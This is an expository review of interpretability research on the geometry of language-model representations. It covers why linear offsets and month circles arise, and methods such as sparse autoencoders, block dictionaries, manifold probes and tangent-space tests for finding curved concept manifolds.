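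The circle could also fit the view that all features are one-dimensional. If the weekdays occupy only seven directions, they could be seven separate features that share a plane, like the five features in the toy model's pentagon, with similar days next to each other. This seems a reasonable reading of the evidence from Gupta and colleagues. The same reading is less attractive for character counts. Gurnee and colleagues accept that ten features can describe the curve of character counts, but intermediate counts also lie on it, and one rotation of the whole curve explains what would otherwise take many separate interactions between features.

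The extended hypothesis is harder to refute than the original, because any seven points fit in a six-dimensional flat space. It is a substantial claim only when a concept has many more values than its subspace has dimensions, as with 150 character counts in six dimensions. It is also unclear how many concepts need more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues found only a few interpretable multidimensional features among their 1,000 groups, and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method missed most of them.

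## Why these shapes arise

Similar straight and curved arrangements of concepts appear in many models, so researchers have looked for causes the models share. The main candidates are the training objective, the transformer's architecture and the statistics of text.

### Parallel offsets from next-token training

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, argue that models represent concepts as straight directions because of the way they learn to predict the next word. They treat each word as a combination of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal and female. The context determines some of these concepts, and the rest vary at random.

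Take contexts that leave gender open, such as "The portrait shows a". As before, the model's log-odds for "queen" against "king" are $\lambda\cdot(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king}))$, where $\lambda$ is the final activation and $\gamma$ gives the unembedding vectors. The log-odds for "woman" against "man" have the same form. Suppose the model has learned that royal and ordinary people are equally likely to be female. The two log-odds are then equal, so

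$$\lambda\cdot\Big[\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big)-\big(\gamma(\text{woman})-\gamma(\text{man})\big)\Big]=0.$$

If this holds for every such context, the two gender differences can differ only along directions perpendicular to all these activations. Apart from those directions, they are the same vector, which is the constant offset of the word analogies.

The condition is strict. If a text collection mentions kings much more often than queens, but men and women about equally, the offsets no longer have to match. But Jiang and colleagues also show that gradient descent, the usual training method, favours parallel offsets without this condition. After "Her Majesty the", the word "king" should have a probability of zero. A softmax probability only approaches zero as the gap between the scores becomes infinite, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Let $v$ be the difference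 vector for one pair of words, $w_f$ the activation when the context requires the female word, and $w_m$ the activation when it requires the male one. Part of the training loss then behaves like

$$L=e^{-v\cdot w_f}+e^{\,v\cdot w_m}.$$

Let $w_f=(1,0)$ and $w_m=(-1,0)$, and suppose the difference $v$ starts at $(0,1)$ for "king" and "queen" but at $(0,-1)$ for "man" and "woman". The two differences initially point in opposite directions, but every gradient step adds a multiple of $(1,0)$ to both. The cosine between them is 0.8 when their first coordinates reach 3, and 0.98 when they reach 10. The starting points matter less as training continues, because the contexts alone determine which way $v$ grows. If the activations are trained as well, $w_f-w_m$ comes to point the same way as $v$, at least when all the vectors start perpendicular and equally long.

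In simulations with three to seven concepts that depended on each other in random ways, the difference vectors for a given concept had an average cosine of 0.97 or more. In Llama 2, the average difference between the activations of French and Spanish sentences aligned more closely with the French-to-Spanish word difference than with the differences for unrelated concepts, as predicted, but the cosines were well below those in the simulations. The theory also predicts that unrelated concepts are nearly perpendicular under the ordinary dot product, which may be why Llama 2 did not need the causal inner product. But the proofs treat the model as a lookup table that can assign any vector to each context. This table has no layers, so the proofs describe only the activations passed to the unembedding.

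### What attention heads can read

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) give an argument from architecture that could apply at every layer. The parts of a transformer often communicate through plain matrices, such as the ones an attention head uses to copy information between positions. If a component reads a feature as $w\cdot x$, it gets the same value from any two activations that differ only in directions perpendicular to $w$. The component can therefore get information about the feature only along $w$, which is the same in every context.

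Saurez and colleagues consider only features that a linear map can decode, so the theorem nearly restates its assumption. It doesn't show that a model has to store its features in a linearly decodable form. Feed-forward networks can extract quantities that no linear map can, such as the product that gives a stone's colour in the Othello example.

In a more informative experiment, they trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of the usual unembedding. The model reached about 95% accuracy on new problems, but a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%, and the numbers did not form a circle. With some random seeds the circle did appear, and in those runs the probe succeeded. A model with a nonlinear output can therefore learn linearly readable answers but doesn't have to. This supports the idea that linear readers encourage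 linear structure, though only for one small arithmetic task.

Saurez and colleagues also predict that a word's activation gives the direction for its concept. They compared the activation for "France" with those for phrases like "the country of the Eiffel Tower". Across four sets of categories in Llama 3 8B, the activation for a category's name was closer to those for phrases about that category than to those for phrases about other categories in 86–98% of attention heads.

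### How often facts appear together

Objective and architecture are the same for every concept in a model, so they can't explain why some relations are linear and others aren't. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for the answer in the training text. For a relation such as a country and its largest city, they approximated the model's computation by

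$$o\approx Ws+b,$$

where $s$ is the subject's activation in a middle layer and $o$ is the final activation, from which the model predicts the object. They computed $W$ from the model's derivatives on eight examples. To test the map, they used it to edit a subject's activation so that the model would give another subject's answer, for instance that Miles Davis plays the guitar. They called the success rate of these edits causality.

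Across 24 relations, causality correlated more strongly with how often the subject and object appeared together in the training text (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59). In two models with 6 and 7 billion parameters, causality was consistently above 90% once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 to 2,000 times on average. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the threshold was about 4,000. This held whether the model reached the threshold early or late in training.

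The relationship is strong enough that linearity scores can be used to estimate how often particular names appeared in a model's training text. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression on one model's linearity scores, then applied it to another model, GPT-J. Its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true frequency 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a regression that used only the model's answer probabilities and accuracy.

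These results are correlations. The study did not change the frequencies and retrain the model, and frequent relations may differ from rare ones in other ways. A model can also recall facts without a good linear map. The 7-billion-parameter model gave the correct constellation for a star 84% of the time when the prompt included examples, but causality for that relation was only 44%. A star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average.

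### The gap between the last layer and the middle layers

Lee and colleagues point out that the proofs from the softmax objective cover the last layer, but in experiments linear probes and steering often work best in the middle layers. For sentiment and toxicity, for example, the performance of both methods peaks there and then declines towards the output. The proofs can't simply be extended to earlier layers, because they rely on log-odds being a linear function of the last activation, and the nonlinear layers in between break that relationship for any earlier activation.

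A concept may become harder to read near the output because the final layers discard information that isn't needed to predict the next word. This wouldn't explain why the concept lay along a straight line in earlier layers.

In *Spectral Principal Paths*, Tian, Lyu and colleagues (2025) propose that concept directions are already present in the input embeddings and that the layers preserve them. At each layer, they find the main direction of the differences in activations between paired inputs that differ in one concept. They prove that this direction turns only slightly between layers if it clearly dominates the others, the average layer update barely rotates it, and the remaining changes have no common pattern across contexts. Small turns can still add up over many layers. At 3 degrees per layer, 32 layers could turn the direction by 96 degrees if every turn went the same way, but by only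 about 17 degrees if the turns were independent.

This account fits concepts that single words already express, but it is less convincing for the truth of a statement, because a sentence can be false without any single word indicating it. A direction preserved through every layer would also be about equally readable at each one, so preservation alone doesn't explain why readability peaks in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this gap as an open problem.

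### From co-occurrence to circles

For curved shapes, the most complete derivation comes from Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They start with simple word-vector models, which learn only from how often words occur near each other. Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ appear close together. Training such a model approximately amounts to finding vectors whose dot products match the matrix

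$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}\approx\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}.$$

An entry in the matrix is positive if two words occur together more often than they would by chance. The best vectors come from the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue.

For months, the entries depend almost entirely on the time between them. January and February co-occur about as strongly as November and December. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because moving both months forward by the same amount leaves the entry unchanged. Let $c_d$ be the entry for months $d$ apart, with $c_{-d}=c_d$ and December followed by January. If we multiply the matrix by a wave with $k$ cycles per year, we get

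$$\sum_{d} c_d\cos\frac{2\pi k(m+d)}{12}=\Big[\sum_d c_d\cos\frac{2\pi kd}{12}\Big]\cos\frac{2\pi km}{12},$$

where $d$ runs over all twelve offsets. The sine terms cancel because offsets forwards and backwards have equal weight. The result is the same wave multiplied by a constant, so the wave is an eigenvector, and the bracket is its eigenvalue $\mu_k$. The sine wave has the same eigenvalue. Up to an overall scale, month $m$ therefore has the vector

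$$\Big(\sqrt{\mu_1}\cos\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\ \sqrt{\mu_1}\sin\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\ \sqrt{\mu_2}\cos\tfrac{4\pi m}{12},\ \sqrt{\mu_2}\sin\tfrac{4\pi m}{12},\ \dots\Big).$$

The first two coordinates trace a circle once a year. The next two go around twice a year, which bends the circle up and down. In three dimensions the curve is saddle-shaped, like the edge of a Pringle crisp.

The size of these ripples depends on how quickly co-occurrence falls with time. In Wikipedia it falls roughly exponentially. If the year has length 2 and co-occurrence decays by a factor of $e$ over a distance $\sigma$, then in the limit of many evenly spaced dates, the variance of harmonic $n$ is proportional to

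$$a_n^2=\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}.$$

For $\sigma=1$, a decay over six months, this gives:

| Harmonic | Times around per year | $a_n^2$ | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.184 | 59% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.049 | 16% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.022 | 7% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.013 | 4% |

The first harmonic has about 3.7 times the variance of the second (3.5 times if we use twelve months instead of the limit). In the formula, this ratio is between 1 and 4 for any $\sigma$, so the ripples are never negligible, even though they aren't visible in a plot of the top two principal components.

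Historical years don't wrap around, so the same reasoning gives an open curve whose waves don't complete a whole number of cycles over the period. Karkada and colleagues found such curves in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B. The word-vector curve has kinks around the two world wars, where the large number of articles breaks the symmetry. For US states, where co-occurrence depends on distance in two dimensions, the leading components vary slowly across the map.

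The success of linear probes for latitude, longitude and dates is compatible with curved representations, because a probe can add up the waves to approximate a straight line, as a Fourier series does. For a one-dimensional quantity such as the year, the bound on the squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of components the probe uses.

Binary attributes such as gender produce parallel offsets instead. Korchinski and colleagues had already derived these offsets from the same matrix, and Karkada and colleagues show that when season and gender affect co-occurrence independently, the month circle and the gender offset lie in perpendicular subspaces. These shapes can arise without the model doing calendar arithmetic, which may explain why GPT-2 has weekday and month circles but answers few calendar questions correctly.

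### Removing the months' own co-occurrences

The circle of months can arise even without sentences that mention two months. Karkada and colleagues simulated removing every such sentence by setting the co-occurrence of each pair of months to its chance level, which makes the months' entries with each other zero. Word vectors with 1,000 dimensions, for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, still placed the months in a circle in the right order. The dot products between the months even came close to those entries' original values.

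The missing information comes from other words. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "hurricane" shows the reverse pattern. Suppose word $i$ is most common at time of year $t_i$, and its frequency at time $t$ is

$$P(i\mid t)=P(i)\,\big(1+g(t-t_i)\big),$$

where $g$ is largest at zero. If words depend on each other only through the season, the co-occurrence of any two seasonal words depends only on the time between their peaks. The month matrix is then a small part of a much larger matrix with the same symmetry. The large matrix's leading eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, whereas the edit changes only 144 entries.

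Ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not recover it. The limited number of dimensions also matters because it restricts the vectors to the strongest patterns in the edited matrix, one of which is season. If there were as many dimensions as words, the vectors could reproduce the whole matrix, including its zeros.

The experiment changes the statistics only for simple word vectors. The evidence for language models is weaker. Their activations have the predicted shapes, but nobody has retrained a large model on text with a different symmetry.

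### Chords and stars

Some sets of concepts have richer symmetries than the months, which can only shift around a cycle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to any group, a set of transformations that can be combined and undone. If every transformation in the group leaves the co-occurrence matrix unchanged, the word vectors consist of the group's irreducible representations. These are the smallest sets of patterns that the transformations mix only among themselves. For shifts around a cycle, each set is a cosine wave and a sine wave of the same frequency, which produces the same circles as before.

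Musical chords provide a test with a different symmetry group. Its operations are transposing a chord and turning it upside down, which swaps major and minor. Storan and colleagues counted how often each pair of the 24 major and minor chords occurs close together in 371 Bach chorales. A matrix with exact symmetry under both operations accounted for 82% of the variation in the counts. For such a matrix, the theory predicts two interleaved circles, one of major and one of minor chords. After rotation to the best fit, the vectors learned from the chorales matched the prediction with an average cosine of 0.98, and the chords followed the circle of fifths that musicians use. ChordBERT, a transformer trained on chord sequences, showed the same arrangement with a cosine of 0.91. But Storan and colleagues calculated the prediction for this model from its own activations instead of from chord counts,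 so the result doesn't test the link between the arrangement and the data.

They also reanalysed an earlier finding that language models place stars and other celestial objects on a sphere. If the co-occurrence of two objects depends only on the angle between them in the sky, the patterns should be spherical harmonics, the equivalent of waves on a sphere. These come in blocks of three, five and seven components, and only the first block is an ordinary sphere. Five of seven language models had the predicted blocks in order. Word vectors trained on only four astronomy books gave a rougher version of this structure, with an average cosine of 0.55 between an object's predicted and true position.

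### Distance along a curve

When a concept lies on a curve, it isn't obvious whether the straight-line distance between two activations or the length of the path along the curve reflects meaning. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, give conditions under which the path along the curve does. They treat a concept as a set of values with a distance $d$ between them, such as the number of days between two dates, and make two assumptions:

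- Each value $z$ corresponds to exactly one vector $\phi(z)$ of length 1, and the correspondence is continuous.
- For nearby values, the cosine similarity is $g(d^2)$, where $g$ is a smooth function that decreases at zero.

For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine. Because $g(0)=1$, nearby values satisfy

$$\|\phi(z)-\phi(z')\|^2=2-2g(d^2)\approx-2g'(0)\,d^2.$$

Each small step along the curve is therefore $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ times the corresponding step in the concept. Because this factor is the same everywhere, the length of any path along the curve is proportional to the length of the matching path through the concept's values. The shortest paths also match, so geodesic distance measures distance in meaning, though cosine similarity between distant points may not.

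Modell and colleagues tested this by linking each activation to its nearest neighbours and measuring the shortest route between activations along these links. For the dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, the lengths of these routes correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between dates. Colours fitted the colour wheel less well. In GPT-2, the years of the 20th century lay in almost perfect order, but the distances between them did not match the number of years. They did match, with a correlation of 0.99, after the researchers replaced each year by $\log(2019-\text{year})$, where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. On that scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is about 4.6 times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910. It makes sense for recent years to take up more room, but the researchers chose this scale after the first one had failed, so the good fit is weaker evidence than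 if they had chosen it in advance.

The text embeddings also fitted only after projection onto the first few principal components. This may be because, in the theory of Karkada and colleagues, exponential decay makes the similarity of nearby values fall in proportion to $d$, not $d^2$, which violates the second assumption. With all its harmonics, the ideal curve would be so jagged that its length would be infinite. Keeping only the first few harmonics makes it smooth and restores the assumption. Path lengths along such a curve therefore depend on how many components one keeps.

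Modell and colleagues also suggest why bending could be useful. On a flat circle of months, January and July are opposite each other, so no weighted sum of the coordinates can be high for both. Adding the second harmonic makes this possible. A curve that bends through more dimensions lets later layers compute more functions of the same value with a single matrix.

### Similar geometry in different models

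If training data shape the geometry, models trained on similar data should have similar geometry. Huh and colleagues proposed a strong version of this idea in 2024, the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that capable models converge on a shared statistical picture of the world, even when some are trained on text and others on images.

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, studied 23 language models from six families, with up to 32 billion parameters. They compared how models arrange words and how context moves them. For about 1,000 words, they subtracted each word's activation in a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept", from its activation in a prompt about, for example, the feelings the word evokes. The words moved in many directions, and the first principal component of these movements explained only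 7–15% of the variance. Abstract words varied more in direction than concrete ones.

Two models have different axes and often different numbers of dimensions, so one can't compare their vectors directly. Hu and colleagues instead tabulated the similarity between every pair of movements in each model, then compared the tables. How well a model's table agreed with that of the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, correlated at 0.78 with the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, but only at 0.31 with the model's size. They also predicted a word's movement in one model better than chance by averaging the movements of other words in that model, with weights from a second model's table.

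The similarity between the 23 models is good evidence that the geometry isn't an accident of one training run. It doesn't show that the data is the cause, because all 23 are transformers that learned to predict the next token, probably from overlapping text. The month circles are better evidence for the role of data, because they also appear in simple word vectors, which involve no transformer layers. Hu and colleagues also report that co-occurrence statistics can't account for all the similarity between models, and that scrambling the context destroys this similarity. If so, a theory based on pairs of words will explain only part of the shared structure.

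### Structure built by computation

The co-occurrence theory applies to words that have their own row in the matrix. No word in the training text stands for "42 characters since the last line break", yet Claude 3.5 Haiku computes that count and represents it on a rippled curve. Ripples alone are therefore not enough to tell whether a curve came from word statistics or from a computation. A theory of word pairs also can't explain the fractal that Shai and colleagues found, because a belief about a hidden state depends on the whole preceding sequence.

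In word vectors, "May" lies off the circle formed by the other months because it is also a verb. Gemma 2 has the same distortion when given the word alone, but after "The month of the year is", the months form a better circle with each layer. Karkada and colleagues have no theory of how context corrects the distortion. They suggest that models form grids from a long prompt by computing co-occurrences within it and doing something similar to factorising the co-occurrence matrix. This would explain why the grids look distorted at the edges, but they haven't tested it.

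The symmetry theory also predicts only where the words lie. It places the twelve months on a curve without implying that the points between them have meaning, so it is compatible with Gupta and colleagues' finding that points between weekdays don't represent times of day.

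## Finding curved structure without labels

Researchers found most of the curves described so far by choosing a concept in advance, such as the months or a character count, and averaging the activations for each of its values. This approach can't find curves for concepts nobody thought to test. Newer methods look for curved structure without labels, or with labels but no assumed shape. Most start from the same model of what makes up an activation.

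### Activations as sums of points

Bhalla and colleagues assume that an activation is a sum of points, one from each of a few manifolds:

$$x=\sum_{i\in S} m_i,\qquad m_i\in\mathcal M_i.$$

Each concept the model represents has its own manifold $\mathcal M_i$, and $S$ lists the few that matter for the current input. For "a cold Tuesday in 1987", the sum might include a point on a temperature line, a point on the weekday circle and a point on a curve of years. The linear hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a ray, meaning the non-negative multiples of one direction $c_i$. Then $m_i=a_ic_i$, and the activation is $\sum_i a_ic_i$, which is the form an SAE assumes.

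Engels and colleagues had already replaced each direction with a small flat subspace. The new model also restricts each concept to a particular shape inside its subspace. The subspace needs $k$ dimensions, where $k$ is 2 for a circle, 3 for a helix and about 6 for the curve of character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Bhalla and colleagues treat the model as a working assumption, and describe the word "manifold" as "partly hope".

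### Capture, shattering and dilution

An SAE can reconstruct a curve well and still represent it in a form that is hard to recognise. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three cases, which the weekday circle can illustrate:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of features spans the circle's plane. The same features describe every day, and their strengths change smoothly from one day to the next.
- **Shattering:** each feature covers its own stretch of the circle. There might be seven features, one per day, that are almost never active together.
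- **Dilution:** many redundant features cover the circle in overlapping groups. There might be twenty features, of which six are active for Monday and a partly different six for Tuesday.

They call both shattering and dilution "tiling". Formally, an SAE captures a manifold $\mathcal M$ if some group $G$ of at most $k$ features satisfies

$$\Big\|m-\sum_{i\in G}z_i d_i\Big\|\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every } m\in\mathcal M,$$

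where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $d_i$ its direction. This is slightly too strict for SAEs whose strengths can't be negative. Two such features reach only the wedge between their directions, so a circle centred on the origin needs at least three.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that an ideal sparse decoder achieves capture if the right $k$ features exist, reconstruction is good, and no two features in the dictionary have a cosine above $1/(2k-1)$. This limit is 1/3 for a circle and 1/11 for a curve in six dimensions. The largest cosine between any two of 32,768 random directions in 4,096 dimensions is already about 1/11, so the theorem is of little use for predicting how real SAEs treat complicated curves.

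To see what trained SAEs do, they built artificial data from 48 known manifolds: six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, discs and line segments. Each 128-dimensional data point was the sum of points from four of these manifolds. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features on two million data points, allowing between 3 and 25 features to be active at once. For each manifold, they checked how much of its contribution a few features could reconstruct.

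The SAEs captured manifolds best when about four features could be active, the same as the number of manifolds present. With fewer, unrelated manifolds had to share features, and with more, the SAEs shifted into dilution. Even at the best setting, capture can only be partial, because about four features have to represent four manifolds that have about ten coordinates in total on average. The test is also fairly easy. All 48 manifolds together need about 126 dimensions, so they could fit into 128 without overlapping, although the random placement made them overlap. Language models probably have to pack their concepts more tightly.

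The second test used the residual stream at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on 500 million tokens: ReLU with a penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK (which limits the number of active features across a batch rather than for each activation) and Matryoshka (which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size). They kept only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance, and looked at concepts such as colours, temperatures, ages, weekdays and years.

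On average, the variance explained kept rising with more features, and levelled off only when there were many more features than the number of dimensions each manifold needs. This dilution occurred on the curve of years, where some features responded to the last digit and were active every ten years, while others indicated the decade. The top examples for any single feature would not suggest that the years form a curve.

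Curvature may not be the whole reason, because Bhalla and colleagues list several of these concepts, including age and temperature, as lines, and we can't tell from an average over all the concepts whether the SAEs handled the lines better. They also found that SAEs of different types agreed closely when compared only on points from one manifold, even though their individual features matched poorly. This supports their view that much of the disagreement between SAEs comes from dividing up the same shape in different ways.

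### Grouping features by when they are active

If an SAE spreads a manifold over many features, one could try to regroup the features afterwards. Engels and colleagues grouped features whose directions were similar. This can miss features that belong together, because features that capture a plane may be perpendicular, and features for distant parts of a curve may point in unrelated directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which features are active together, using the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets.

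Let $s_i$ be 1 when feature $i$ is active and −1 when it isn't. The model gives each pattern of activity the probability

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly features $i$ and $j$ depend on each other once all the other features are known, and it is zero if they are independent given those features. Suppose feature C is active on half of all tokens. Features A and B are each active on 80% of the tokens where C is active and 20% of the tokens where it isn't, and they are independent of each other once C is known. A and B have a correlation of 0.36, but their coupling is zero because C explains all of that correlation. The coupling can correct for a common cause like this only if the SAE has a feature for it.

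Captured manifolds should produce positive couplings, since their features are active together. Shattered ones should produce negative couplings, since a token about Monday is rarely also about Tuesday, and diluted ones should produce a mixture. The method therefore searches for groups of features with strong couplings of either sign. Any set of alternatives, such as dog breeds, would produce strong negative couplings even without a curve, so Bhalla and colleagues also check that each group's activity is concentrated in a few dimensions.

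On the artificial data, the method recovered the shapes of all eight types of manifold. For Llama, they first compared five measures of similarity on nine features known to belong to colours, weekdays or temperature. The Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is, separated the three groups best, while the cosine between feature directions failed. Applied to a whole BatchTopK SAE, the method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group they hadn't looked for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is.

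Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless call this kind of grouping a workaround. Many features respond to parts of several manifolds, which makes the couplings less clear, and a grouping can't be better than the features it starts from. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, report trying similar coupling analyses on vision models "without great success".

### Dictionaries of subspaces

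The alternative is to train a dictionary whose basic unit already has several dimensions. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, divide an SAE's features into small blocks and limit the number of active blocks instead of active features. One version computes

$$z_g=D_g x,\qquad \hat x=\sum_{g\in \text{top }k}D_g^\top z_g,$$

where the rows of $D_g$ are a few perpendicular unit vectors and the top $k$ blocks are those with the largest $\|z_g\|$. (The published version also rescales the result slightly.) A block that spans the weekday plane has the same length $\|z_g\|$ for all seven days, so it is active for every one of them, and the direction of $z_g$ identifies the day. On artificial sums of manifolds, the blocks recovered 93–97% of the variance of each manifold's contribution, compared with about 53% for an ordinary SAE.

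That comparison favours the new method, because it matches each manifold with one unit and a single SAE feature can't describe a circle. Jerpelea and Ananthram ran a fairer comparison on 64 lines and 64 curved shapes in 128 dimensions, in which the SAE's features could also be grouped after training. They tested the methods on shapes that appeared independently and on shapes that tended to appear together.

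| Method | Independent shapes | Correlated shapes |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single features | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, best grouping after training | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Blocks of three dimensions | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The scores are the average share of a shape's variance that the method recovered. By this measure, grouping after training closes much of the gap, but correlations between concepts cause grouping errors. Some shapes split across two blocks even when there were as many blocks as shapes. Every shape split when twice as many blocks could be active as there were shapes present. In a real model, nobody knows the right number of blocks. A rule that makes overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%.

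Choosing the block size is another difficulty. Jerpelea and Ananthram mixed blocks of one, two and three dimensions, and in every variant the shapes ended up in blocks of the wrong size. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead adds a penalty that shrinks the dimensions a block doesn't need. The tests on real activations by Fel and colleagues, and by Jerpelea and Ananthram, used vision models, so they don't show how well blocks work on language.

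Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, did test a language model, with a different kind of unit. An ordinary SAE feature depends on a reading $w\cdot x$. A unit of a bilinear autoencoder depends on a weighted sum of squared readings:

$$z=\sum_j \lambda_j\,(v_j\cdot x)^2.$$

For a point at angle $\theta$ on a unit circle in the plane of $v_1$ and $v_2$, the squared reading along $v_1$ is $\cos^2\theta$, which is zero at two points on the circle. Adding the squared reading along $v_2$ gives $\cos^2\theta+\sin^2\theta=1$ at every point. A single unit with two terms can therefore detect the whole circle, and one with three terms can detect a sphere. However, $x$ and $-x$ give the same value, so the unit can't distinguish opposite points.

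Dooms and colleagues trained these autoencoders on Qwen 3.5, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters. At every layer they tested, units that combined several squared readings gave better reconstructions than units with only one. At layer 18, five dimensions were enough to describe most of the combined units. One unit placed uses of the word "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol, and another separated "for" in "for example" from its other uses.

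But a unit with several dimensions doesn't necessarily represent a curve. Some of the units combined several straight directions, and others contained separate clusters. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), which used an earlier version of the method, found that most concepts were linear. The units are also about as unstable as SAE features. Only 15–50% of the individual units agreed between autoencoders trained with different sparsity penalties, although the overall subspaces agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. Dooms and colleagues leave causal tests to future work.

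### Probing for a curve of unknown shape

When labels are available, one can let the data choose the shape. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, starts from the fact that an ordinary linear probe tries to predict a fixed quantity, such as the year a song came out. Modell's Manifold Probe also learns which function of the year to predict. It looks for a function $f$ and weights $w$ and $b$ that minimise

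$$\mathbb E\big[(f(z)-w\cdot x-b)^2\big],$$

where $z$ is the year and $x$ the activation. The function must have mean 0 and variance 1, which rules out the useless solution $f=0$, and a penalty keeps it smooth. The method then finds a second function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Finally, it regresses the activations on each function $f_j$ to find the vector $u_j$ along which the model encodes it. The estimated curve is

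$$\phi(z)=u_1f_1(z)+u_2f_2(z)+\dots$$

For months arranged in a circle, the first two functions would be a cosine and a sine, and the researcher wouldn't have to propose a circle beforehand.

Modell applied the probe to Llama 2 7B, using 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020 and 17,381 places in the United States. The most predictable function of time was almost the same as the year, but several others were also predictable, and together they roughly separated the decades. For places, many functions picked out individual states, and the best one was easier to predict than latitude or longitude. The earlier linear probes for dates and coordinates had therefore found only part of the information that can be read linearly from the activations.

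Modell also added points from the fitted curve of years to the activations, which made Llama more likely to give a release date near the chosen year. This worked best at layers 8–14 and stopped working by layer 20. The result is evidence that the model uses the subspace. It doesn't show that the bends in the curve matter, because Modell compared this steering only with no intervention, and not with steering along a single year direction.

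The method assumes that the concept's value is independent of everything else in the activation. Release dates probably violate this assumption, since no hip-hop songs date from the 1950s, so a curve fitted to release dates may partly trace changes in genre. Modell estimates that state-of-the-art models might require tens of thousands of labelled examples.

### Tangent and normal parts

*How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that needs neither labels nor a dictionary. If a concept lies on a ray, making it slightly stronger moves the activation along the ray, and the result is still a possible activation. The concept's direction is therefore in the tangent space at that point. But if a concept lies on a circle around the origin, moving the activation straight outwards takes it off the circle.

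Consider an activation with a linear concept of strength 2 along the first axis and a point on a unit circle in the other two, $h=(2,\,0.6,\,0.8)$. The possible small movements are along $(1,0,0)$, which changes the strength, and along $(0,-0.8,0.6)$, which goes around the circle. These two directions span the tangent space. Projecting $h$ onto it gives

$$P_T h=(2,0,0),\qquad P_N h=h-P_T h=(0,\,0.6,\,0.8).$$

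The tangent part $P_Th$ contains exactly the linear concept, and the normal part $P_Nh$ contains exactly the circular one.

In a real model, one first has to estimate the tangent space. Mackey and colleagues mainly take the directions between similar token embeddings at the input and use the model's derivatives to calculate the corresponding directions at a later layer. They also try a simpler method, PCA on an activation's nearest neighbours at the same layer.

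Mackey and colleagues checked the test on a small network with a 16-dimensional residual stream, which learned to add two numbers modulo 53 and to reproduce a list of eight numbers, two of them non-zero. The network used two circles, which occupied four dimensions, for the addition and kept the list in an eight-dimensional subspace. When they kept only the tangent part of the activation, the network still reproduced the list, but its accuracy on the sums fell to chance. When they kept only the normal part, the sums stayed correct and the list was badly damaged. The nearest-neighbour method was much noisier. An SAE trained on the same activations used 22 of its 28 features to tile the surface formed by the two circles, and the share of each feature that lay in the normal part distinguished these 22 from the other six almost perfectly.

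This network was close to an ideal case because its circles were centred on the origin and all the concepts fitted into perpendicular subspaces. For language models, Mackey and colleagues used the J-lens, a method that translates an activation into words the model is disposed to output. They applied it to the whole activation and to each part, using six sets of prompts with known expected words, such as the intermediate result of a calculation or the correct form of a misspelt word. The table gives the expected word's typical rank (lower is better) and, in brackets, the share of cases in which it was in the top ten.

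| Model | Whole activation | Tangent part | Normal part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 462 (41%) | 137 (55%) | 9,609 (1%) |
| OLMo-2 7B | 251 (51%) | 170 (42%) | 528 (35%) |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 24 (60%) | 19 (57%) | 279 (21%) |

In all three models, the tangent part contains most of what the J-lens can read. Discarding the normal part clearly helped only in Qwen. In the other two models, doing so made the expected word reach the top ten less often. Arithmetic was an exception. In OLMo, the normal part alone gave better results than the whole activation, and in LLaMA, removing either part made results worse, which fits the evidence that models represent numbers partly on circles.

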